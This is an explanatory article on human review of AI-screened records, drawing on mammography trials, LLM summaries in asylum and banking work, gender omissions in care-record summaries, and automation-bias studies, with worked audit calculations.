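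A scan cleared by the AI cannot lead to a recall, so all the recalls under the AI strategy came from the third of scans that people still read. Based on the published rates, the strategy led to about 220 more recalls and detected about 30 more cancers. The share of recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis was almost the same with and without the strategy, at 13.2%. Whether the extra cancers detected justify the extra recalls depends on how harmful false positives are compared with false negatives, as it does for the insurer.

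Across the two strategies, radiologists found 252 cancers. The AI strategy alone found 54 of them and standard reading alone found 24. Of those 24, 11 were in scans that the software had cleared and 13 were in scans that radiologists had read with AI support and not recalled. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares the 11 with the 54, which makes its product look slightly better than it should. The comparable figures, 24 and 54, still favour the AI strategy. The company adds that 91% of the cancers the AI strategy missed had been spotted by only one of the two standard readers, so many were probably subtle.

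Nine of the 11 known cancers in cleared scans were in tomosynthesis scans, which combine several X-ray images into a three-dimensional picture. The reported workload reductions imply that the software cleared about 10,800 ordinary digital mammograms and 9,100 tomosynthesis scans. That is one known cancer per 5,400 cleared mammograms and one per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans. The mammogram rate is close to the MASAI figure for the same scores. With so few cancers, the gap between the two scan types could shrink in a larger trial, but it is still a reason to check a threshold separately for each type before relying on it.

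The count of 11 is also a minimum, because it leaves out any cancer in a cleared scan that the standard readers also missed at the time. The trial could not compare interval cancers between the two kinds of reading, because every woman received both.

The case for leaving low-scoring scans unread is still serious. At 50 examinations an hour, the MASAI radiologists would have spent about 100 hours reading scans that scored 1 to 7 for each cancer they found among them. The software's score does not determine whether to spend that time. A programme with long waiting lists might help more women by using those hours for something else, while another might consider an earlier diagnosis well worth the time.

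ScreenPoint Medical says that neither its US clearance nor its European certificate covers this use, and that doctors should not base decisions solely on Transpara's analysis. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the Córdoba researchers have called for more work on the legal and safety questions.

### Why mistakes among cleared records stay hidden

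AITIC could count cancers in cleared scans because radiologists had read those scans anyway. A programme that adopted the AI strategy on its own would lose that comparison and have to wait for interval cancers, which include both cancers that were visible at screening and cancers that were not. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at 119 screening mammograms from women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 31.1%. The other 68.9% looked normal even in hindsight, so a rise in interval cancers wouldn't prove that the software had cleared anything a radiologist would have caught.

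Insurers often lack even that delayed evidence. The insurer in the example would know only about the 800 frauds that its reviewers confirmed, all of which the software had flagged. It would calculate the software's sensitivity from its files as 100%, although the true figure is 80%.

The problem gets worse if the insurer retrains the software on those files. Each past claim needs a label, which for a flagged claim is whatever the reviewer found. Nobody has examined the cleared claims, and the easiest solution is to label them all honest, which would include 200 frauds in the training data as honest claims.

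Suppose that 6% of home nursing claims are fraudulent and the software catches half of these. The recorded fraud rate will be 3%. If the software clears claims with an estimated fraud risk below 5%, a new version that is trained on these records and relies heavily on the type of claim could clear every home nursing claim. A year later, the records would show no fraud in home nursing. The insurer could instead leave cleared claims out of the training data, but then the software would learn only from claims that an earlier version had flagged, and these may be a poor guide to the others. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

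The MASAI team plans to store the trial's mammograms, run later versions of the software on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. An insurer can do the same only once it has a set of claims with known outcomes, including some that the software would clear.

### How many cleared records to check

To get such a set, the insurer can have people read a random sample of cleared claims, as Medicare does each year. The sample has to be random because if a manager picks the claims that look odd to her, the audit will miss whatever looks normal to both her and the software.

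In the example, 200 of the 94,250 cleared claims are fraudulent, or 0.212%. The chance that a randomly chosen claim is honest is therefore 0.99788, and the chance that n of them are all honest is about 0.99788 multiplied by itself n times. For a 95% chance of finding at least one fraud, that second figure must be 5% or less:

0.99788ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99788) ≈ 1,410

So the insurer needs to read about 1,400 cleared claims. Dividing 3 by the share of fraudulent claims gives approximately this number. The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every fraud she reads. If she recognises only 80% of them, she needs to read about 1,760 claims.

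Reading 1,400 more claims would add about a quarter to the reviewers' current load of 5,750. It would probably show that the software clears some frauds, but not how many. An audit of this size finds three frauds on average. If it found three, the 95% confidence interval for frauds among all cleared claims would run from about 40 to 590, which corresponds to a sensitivity of between 58% and 95% for the software. Even if the audit found none, the software could have missed almost 200. To estimate the number of missed frauds to within about 50% either way, the insurer would have to read around 7,200 cleared claims, more than its reviewers read now.

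An audit has to be larger when the problem it looks for is rarer. At AITIC's overall rate of one known cancer per 1,800 cleared scans, a programme would have to read about 5,400 cleared scans for a 95% chance of finding at least one cancer. At the MASAI rate for scores of 1 to 7, it would have to read about 15,000.

An insurer can learn more from a limited audit by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where fraud may be more common, and then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. In the interim results of MASAI, a breast-screening trial, 30 of the 36 cancers with scores below 10 had scores of 8 or 9. The audit should still include some of the lowest-scoring claims, because a type of fraud that the software was never trained to recognise could score low.

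The cost formula only works if the probabilities are right, and the insurer can't check the probabilities for cleared claims without reading some of those claims. The formula itself doesn't justify this reading, since every audited claim is below the threshold. The audit also provides correct labels for retraining. It will be more reliable if the insurer mixes the sampled claims into the ordinary queue without marking them, because a reviewer who knows the software has already cleared a claim may not read it carefully.

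## What changes when a language model summarises the record for the reviewer?

A reviewer who sees only a fraud score of 0.91 still has to open the file to find out what is suspicious about the claim. A language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to produce text, can go through the file for the reviewer, select the facts that seem relevant, draft a reason for the decision and sometimes write the letter to the claimant. The software then gathers and analyses much of the information, and the reviewer may end up judging the summary instead of the record.

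The UK Home Office recently piloted a language model tool that summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that officials with the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. The Home Office also checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality in both groups.

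But before officials saw the summaries, specialists read them all and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had information missing. The pilot therefore compared ordinary work with work based on checked summaries, and couldn't show what officials would do with an inaccurate or incomplete one.

The tool went into regular use in April 2026. Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, says that officials must still read all the evidence before they decide a claim. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the campaign group Open Rights Group, says that experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July and found a higher error rate than in the pilot. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries (22%) failed. The Home Office has not published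 the form its checkers used, so it is unclear how serious these failures were. But because so few summaries are checked, most faulty ones presumably now reach the officials.

Illingworth also claims that the summary is what the decision-maker "actually reads", which contradicts the minister. Practice probably varies. Some users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and an official who read the transcript last month loses little by using it that way. An official with a backlog might read the summary first and then skim the transcript to confirm it.

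Checking the summary properly would also take time. The pilot version didn't show where in the transcript each piece of information came from, and some officials said they saved little time for that reason. If a summary contains 20 statements and finding each one in the transcript takes a little over a minute, checking them all uses up the 23 minutes.

### A bank alert with one fact missing

Banks have a similar use for written summaries. When software flags a payment for possible fraud or money laundering, an analyst usually has to collect information from several systems and write up her findings. FinTech Global, a trade news site, reported in February 2026 that Isaac, a tool sold by WorkFusion, gathers the data, applies rules and decision trees, and produces a report with the main anomalies and a recommended course of action. It handles clear-cut alerts automatically and passes ambiguous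 ones to people.

The article credits Isaac with cutting analysts' research time by more than 70% and letting them process two to three times as many cases. These are the vendor's claims about one unnamed customer, and they don't include an error rate. Even if they are accurate, analysts might have used some of the lost research time to find facts that the report left out.

Here is an invented example. A bank's software flags the account of Mr Hale, who is retired. His file contains four relevant entries:

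- His pension is £1,900 a month.
- On 3 March he told a branch adviser that he was selling his late sister's house and would send half the money to his brother in Portugal. The adviser saw a solicitor's letter about the sale and made a note.
- On 14 April he received £182,000 from a law firm.
- On 15 April he sent £91,000 to a new payee in Portugal.

The software drafts this report for the analyst:

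> The customer is retired and has a pension of £1,900 a month. On 14 April he received £182,000 from a law firm, about 96 times his monthly income. The next day he sent half of it to a new payee in Portugal. Moving a large sum quickly to a new foreign payee can be a sign of money laundering. The recommendation is to report the customer to the authorities.

Every sentence in the draft is true, but it leaves out the note from 3 March, which shows that Mr Hale had announced the payment six weeks in advance. If the analyst saw the note, she would confirm the sale and probably close the alert, but from the draft alone she would probably report him.

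The reviewer could check every sentence of the draft against the file, find no mistakes, and still miss an omission, because this check only catches false statements. To find an omission, she has to read the file without knowing what she is looking for, which is what the bank bought the tool to avoid.

### What models leave out

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) looked for omissions in summaries of real care records, using social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London. Rickman made a second version of each description with only the person's gender changed, then had four models summarise both versions at six lengths. Any consistent difference between the summaries for men and women had to come from the models.

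Llama 3, a model from Meta, showed no significant differences between summaries about men and women. Google's Gemma used more terms about physical health for men (15,065, compared with 14,391 for women) and more about mental health (3,623, compared with 3,351). In one pair of summaries, the man's listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

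Gemma also changed the emphasis. It summarised one 84-year-old man as living alone with a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility. When the same record described a woman, Gemma summarised her as independent despite her limitations. Councils allocate care according to need, and a manager who reads the woman's summary could easily conclude that she needs less care.

Rickman checked the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, out of about 1.6 million opportunities, in which a term appeared in a summary but not in the original text. The differences in Gemma's summaries therefore came mostly from leaving information out of the women's.

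The overall gap in physical health terms was only about 5%, and Rickman didn't test whether managers would make different decisions. Llama 3 and Gemma were small models from 2024, the other two models dated from 2019, and the descriptions were no longer than 500 words, much shorter than a full care record. But a manager couldn't detect even a large gap from her own caseload, because she sees one summary of each woman and can't tell that the model would have been more explicit about a man. Someone has to compare summaries of records that differ only in gender, for each model and type of record. Rickman notes that other researchers found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

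Research on systematic reviews, which try to collect all the research on a question, gives a rough idea of how much a reader can lose by judging from a summary. Reviewers usually screen titles and abstracts first, then read the full text of the articles that remain. An abstract is also a summary, though written by a person rather than a language model.

*Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested language models on 16,248 articles about seven dangerous pathogens. Epidemiologists had already decided which articles belonged in their reviews, and the study treated those decisions as correct. Recall, another name for sensitivity, is the share of their chosen articles that the screening kept. The F1 score combines recall with precision, so it also falls when irrelevant articles get through. One model, gpt-oss-120b, screened the full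 texts in three different arrangements:

| Who screened the abstracts | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| People | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Nobody: the model went straight to the full texts | 0.89 | 0.73 |

The 0.92 slightly favours people. Every article in the epidemiologists' final selection had, by definition, passed their own abstract screening, so they couldn't have missed any of them at that step. The study therefore doesn't show that people miss fewer relevant articles than the model does.

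The other two rows are a fairer comparison because the same model did all the screening. It kept 89 of every 100 relevant articles when it read them in full, but only 81 when it judged them by their abstracts first. Skipping the abstract stage let in more irrelevant articles, and screening took 9.55 hours instead of 4.16. The cost of converting the articles into readable text rose from $37 to $303.

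That may still be worthwhile, because a person can discard an irrelevant article later but may never see a relevant one that the model excluded. The model also took under two seconds to screen a full text, compared with an estimated four minutes for a person. At that speed, the model may be able to screen every full record, with summaries reserved for the people who need them.

### Wrong advice that reads well

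A model can also give reviewers a wrong conclusion with a convincing explanation. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for a randomised trial of how doctors respond to this. They reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 doctors, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

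NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on two groups of doctors, one given error-free AI recommendations and the other given recommendations with deliberately added errors. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the added errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other.

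These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice, so the loss in the other three was probably larger. Because no group worked without AI, the trial measures the harm of wrong advice compared with right advice, but doesn't show how either group would have done alone. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the trial can't show whether the training helped, since every doctor had taken it.

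Even when a model cites its sources, reviewers may abandon right answers after seeing its output. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system that attached citations to its answers. Forty-six dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each. After answering each question alone, they saw the system's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

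The citations seemed to make doctors more willing to accept both good and bad advice:

| Situation | Doctor saw a supporting citation | Doctor saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, system right: doctor switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, system wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The second row covers only 48 decisions. The researchers also relied on each doctor's opinion of whether the citations supported the answer, rather than assigning supporting citations at random. A doctor who already found the answer persuasive might have judged its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference. Still, doctors changed 15 of the 23 decisions in the worst cell from right to wrong after looking at the evidence, so requiring reviewers to look at the cited source wouldn't have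 prevented those errors.

A source can also be real and accurate but irrelevant to the claim. The epidemiologists who checked gpt-oss-120b's work in the systematic review study found that it sometimes confused an article's new findings with earlier research that the article cited. A reviewer who searched the article for a number the model reported would find it there, but might not notice that it came from a different study.

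Sánchez suggests that written conclusions are harder to use well than marks on an image. A radiologist can look at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This hypothesis would help explain a trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model scored 92% on its own. If the doctors couldn't tell when the model's advice was good, they would have wasted much of it.

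Telling reviewers where to concentrate can make checking less work. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors worked on six cases, again with errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but it means that language models also influence which recommendations people check carefully.

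### When a summary helps

The alternative to a summary is often a hurried look at part of the file. Rickman points out that electronic care records can cover decades, too much for staff to read, and that people have come to avoidable harm because workers didn't know about important details in them. An analyst with 40 alerts to clear might have missed the note about Mr Hale's house even without a summary. A model that searched his whole file for innocent explanations could have put that note at the top.

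Doctors don't always copy what a model gives them, either. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real medical practice. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes who had used the chatbot's material, did little better than chance, and concluded that the doctors hadn't simply adopted its content. But the result would look much the same if the doctors had mostly ignored it, and it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake by the chatbot.

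The point at which the reviewer sees the model's work also matters. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that UK immigration judges may use Microsoft's Copilot to compare a decision with summaries of the evidence and arguments, and to identify anything they failed to address. This poses little risk if the judge has already reached her own view. If the software flags a point she has covered, she spends a minute checking, and if it misses an omission, she is no worse off than without it.

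The same judges may also use Copilot before the hearing to summarise the evidence, list the disputed issues and fill in a decision template with them. Their instructions forbid them to use it for analysis. But listing the disputed issues involves some judgement about what matters, and an issue missing from the list could be missing from the judge's decision too. The later check won't reveal the omission if it relies on a summary that leaves out the same issue.

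## Do reviewers notice when the software is wrong?

A reviewer who agrees with a wrong recommendation may not have been careless. Software that is usually right should influence her, so she will sometimes make a mistake by following it. Automation bias is the narrower problem of following the software against the other evidence, or without looking at that evidence. To tell the two apart, we need to know how much a recommendation should change her mind.

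### How much weight a flag deserves

In the example of 100,000 insurance claims, 1% were fraudulent. The software flagged 80% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones, so a fraudulent claim was 16 times as likely to be flagged (80% ÷ 5%). Before she sees the software's result, the reviewer should put the odds of fraud at 1 to 99. A flag raises these odds to 16 to 99, a probability of 13.9%. The absence of a flag multiplies the original odds by about 0.21 (20% ÷ 95%), which lowers the probability from 1% to 0.21%. A reviewer who was equally suspicious of flagged and cleared claims would therefore be ignoring good evidence.

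She can treat evidence in the file the same way. Suppose a flagged physiotherapy claim includes signed attendance sheets of a kind that is 20 times as common with honest claims as with fraudulent ones. The odds of fraud fall from 16:99 to 0.8:99, a probability of about 0.8%. She should then release the claim, and refusing it because of the flag would be automation bias.

The same bias can make her miss a fraud that the software cleared. If a cleared claim includes an invoice dated before the accident, and such dates are 50 times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones, the probability of fraud rises from 0.21% to about 9.6%, so she should investigate.

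The multiplication only works if the new evidence is separate from whatever the software used. If the software flagged a claim because of the invoice date, the reviewer shouldn't count the date again. Few reviewers know what a score is based on, so even those who try to weigh it properly will partly be guessing.

One wrong decision is poor evidence of bias, because sensible reviewers also make mistakes. Researchers therefore compare how people judge records when the software is right, when it is wrong and, ideally, when they have no software.

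### Acting on flags and relaxing without them

Human-factors researchers use "compliance" for acting on a flag and "reliance" for relaxing when there isn't one. At the insurer, reviewers comply when they investigate a flagged claim, and they rely on the software when they glance at a cleared claim and pay it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the corresponding mistakes: errors of commission, where someone acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, where someone misses a problem because the software didn't flag it.

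False alarms mainly reduce compliance. Sánchez describes a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, and it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases. A doctor who ignored every alert would usually have been right, and each false alarm would have given her more reason to ignore the next alert, an effect called false-alarm fatigue. At the insurer, about 86% of flags are false, so reviewers might start dismissing flags quickly, including some of the 800 that are frauds.

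The insurer could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the software would then clear more fraudulent claims. Reviewers who see fewer false alarms may also trust the software more.

Reviewers are also more likely to rely on the software when problems are rare. Only about one in 470 cleared claims is fraudulent, so a reviewer who carefully read 100 of them a day would find roughly one fraud a week. A quick glance would have led to the same decisions on the rest. People also adjust to how common a problem is. Radiologists are quicker to suspect cancer in a list where half the women have it than in ordinary screening, where fewer than one in 100 does.

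### A simulated tool with deliberate errors

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues reported an early experiment on automation bias in mammography in 2023. According to the Radiological Society of North America's article *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system.

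The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would come to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

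Experience helped, but when the software's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly. The radiologists had some reason to trust a system that had just been right ten times out of ten, but they also had the images in front of them and were trained to rate them without help.

Both columns come from readings made with suggestions, so the drop combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of any help from good advice. The harm alone was probably smaller than the drop.

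Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher rate than that of products in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The experiment is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a clinic. He also cites another experiment, in which doctors received the same wrong advice, described as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by about the same amount in both cases, so some of what looks like excessive trust in machines may be ordinary deference to advice.

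### Cancers that the software missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, used real software and tracked readers' eyes. *Radiology* published the full study in July 2026. Ten readers from England's public breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they examined the same 60 with Lunit's commercial program, which marked suspicious areas and gave each a score of up to 100.

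The researchers chose many cases that the software had got wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm about a healthy woman in another 14. These are the median results for the two groups:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, for 14 cancers that the software missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity, for 14 healthy women with false alarms | 21% | 39% |

The readers were experienced, and a typical one found ten of the 14 cancers alone but only five or six with the software's help six weeks later.

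The second row is more surprising, because readers did better with the software even though it was wrong. Without it, they wanted to recall most of these healthy women, so the images the software got wrong were also difficult for people. With its false marks, they recalled fewer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram in which six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area as suspicious without the software. When the software marked three areas, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, only two readers wanted a recall, perhaps because the low scores reassured them.

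The reading order could also explain both rows, because every reader worked without AI first and with it second. If readers had become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. This would have been easier to rule out if half the readers had started with AI.

The eye-tracking results count somewhat against that explanation. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' visual search changed only when the software was wrong. For the cancers it missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. For its false alarms, the average fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. Some accounts of the study also report shorter fixations for the missed cancers, which overstates the evidence that readers looked less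 carefully.

The fixation rate fell by only about one fixation per 30-second reading, while the number of cancers found fell by almost half. Taib and colleagues interpret the lower rate as reduced search effort, but the readers may have looked at many of the same places and judged them differently because the software hadn't marked them.

Looking less at unmarked areas isn't always a fault. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists found breast cancer more accurately with AI support, and spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The researchers called this a more efficient search. That is true when the software marks the right area, but the same habit could make a reader miss a cancer elsewhere.

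A week after the eye-tracking study, *Radiology* published a prospective study with a more favourable result. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* that AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate to about that of breast specialists. Pesapane argues in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that both results are real and that hospitals should test the radiologist and the software together. The choice of cases helps to explain the different results, since the eye-tracking study selected cases that the software had got wrong, while the prospective study measured what happened across ordinary cases.

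### PRAIM: what radiologists did in ordinary screening

PRAIM, the German screening study, shows how radiologists act when the records are real. In the AI group, one or both of the two radiologists who read each mammogram used a program called Vara. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes its two functions. The program tagged examinations it classified as clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If the radiologist gave her opinion on one of the most suspicious 1.5% and had found nothing suspicious, a "safety net" alert then marked the area and prompted her to reconsider.

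Radiologists took a median of 16 seconds to read scans tagged normal, 30 seconds for scans with no tag and 99 seconds for safety-net scans. The shorter time for scans tagged normal is partly justified, since most are easy and almost all are normal. The program also offered a separate list of these scans for faster reading. The researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so it is unclear how fast radiologists would have read the same scans without the tag.

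The radiologists didn't treat the tag as final. Of the 154,891 tagged scans in the AI group, 8,032 went to a consensus conference, where radiologists discuss doubtful cases. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. However, for 59% of all women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the program, so some of the 8,032 referrals probably came from a radiologist who had never seen the tag.

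The program also assessed scans in the control group, but hid the results from the radiologists. This allows a rough comparison:

| Scans that the program considered normal | Tag visible to at least one radiologist | Tag hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

Radiologists sent nearly the same share of scans to consensus with or without the tag. But they found only 20 cancers in the tagged scans, compared with the roughly 36 they would have found at the control group's rate.

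That could reflect automation bias, but it's weak evidence. PRAIM wasn't randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the program, and some made that choice after seeing the tag in the worklist. They may have used their usual viewer for scans they had doubts about, which would put more cancers in the control group. With only 45 cancers in total, chance could also explain part of the gap.

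The safety net appeared 2,233 times, and radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, or 48%. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The researchers, two of whom work for Vara, say that radiologists would have missed these cancers without the alerts, although a second reader also checked each woman's scan and might have found some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the women whose alerts were rejected had cancer, so the 48% could reflect good judgement or excessive doubt. The researchers plan to investigate this by following up for two to three years.

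The researchers acknowledge that the normal tag may exploit automation bias. They see a possible benefit, because the tag may make radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman by mistake. The safety net is meant to limit the bias by alerting radiologists only after they have judged the scan. After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, so any additional cancers missed among the tagged scans were outnumbered by the additional cancers found among the rest.

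### When reviewers resist the software

Some reviewers are harder on software than on their colleagues. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested this with mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reader, either one of five radiologists or a commercial program, marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then read every case and could accept, remove or add marks. The researchers chose at random whether a radiologist or the program went first, and whether the second reader knew which. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the program.

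For first opinions that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the opinion came from the program rather than a person. Second readers also corrected more mistakes when they knew whether a person or the program had made them, with the share of cases corrected rising from 13.6% to 19.1%.

Most of this advantage came from false alarms. Across both human and software first readers, the second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%). A false mark shows the reviewer where to look, whereas she has to find a missed cancer on her own.

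The second readers' scepticism also led them to dismiss 13 correct marks, all of which came from the program. Although they were quite good at correcting the program, their final decisions were less accurate when it went first (80.8%) than when a colleague did (85.0%), because it had raised more false alarms.

Radiologists removed 63% of the program's false marks on large benign calcium deposits, but only 21% of those on benign masses. This may be because they know that software often flags harmless calcium. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 12 of 21 readers mentioned this when asked where the AI was unreliable. Reviewers can allow for a mistake they know a tool often makes, but this knowledge doesn't help them catch unfamiliar ones.

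Reviewers can also be too reluctant to trust the software. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Stockholm study of 54,991 women, panels of radiologists discussed flagged mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the panels recalled 14.2% of the women whom a single radiologist had flagged, but only 4.6% of those whom only the AI had flagged. Yet 22% of the women recalled after a flag from only the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a flag from a single radiologist.

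The panels may have picked out the AI's most convincing flags, in which case far fewer than 22% of the flags they dismissed would be cancers. Only follow-up can show whether the panels should have followed the AI more often. In *10 ganger fler cancerfall hittas nar ai har flaggat en mammografiundersokning*, a statement by Capio S:t Göran, the hospital that ran the study, Karin Dembrower says that radiologists tend to agree with one another because they see the same things. If so, a panel might reject a flag because it shows something that all its members had overlooked.

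### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

The most encouraging evidence from real work comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored most reports from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that a child would be reported again or placed outside the home. If the placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

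A technical fault then fed the tool wrong data, often zeros in place of information about the family. Some scores were too low and others too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and looked at what the workers had done, excluding reports that the law required the county to investigate.

The workers paid attention to the tool. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for its mandatory label, and this rose to 71% afterwards. But they didn't always follow the label, and they followed it less often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all the reports that carried it, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

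Hotline workers were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the families and opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. So the hotline workers hadn't been investigating at random.

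The difference between 66% and 57% is modest, though. Workers still investigated most of the reports with a wrong label, compared with only about 45% of reports overall. A "wrong" score here is also just one that differed from what the tool would have calculated with correct data, and the corrected score could still be wrong about the child.

These workers had several advantages. They had heard the call, which the tool hadn't used, and they could look up the family's records, which were often correct even when the tool's data were not. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. An insurance clinician who sees only a software extract of the medical notes, or a new employee who has never worked without the score, might not catch the same errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

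The workers compensated for individual wrong scores, apparently without discovering the fault behind them. The tool displayed a score but not the data it had used. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have found the fault if they had seen the data. They might equally have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records.

### Noticing a conflict and following the software anyway

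A reviewer can read a case correctly and still let the software determine what happens next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training, written reports of 15 invented breast cases. The residents assigned each case a BI-RADS category and chose a biopsy, more imaging, an early follow-up or ordinary annual screening. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was sound in one version and wrong in the other, and each resident saw only one version.

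| Correct answers | Sound estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents: category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage residents: next step | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents: category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced residents: next step | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. The early-stage residents did much worse when the estimates were wrong, especially in deciding what to do next. For cases with cancer, their share of correct next steps fell from 92% to 48%.

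The residents assigned the right category in 93 of the 150 readings with a wrong estimate. In 19.4% of these, or about 18 readings, they still followed the estimate when choosing the next step. A resident might, for example, correctly classify a finding as suspicious but skip the biopsy because the estimated risk was low. An employer who checked only the classifications would miss this kind of automation bias.

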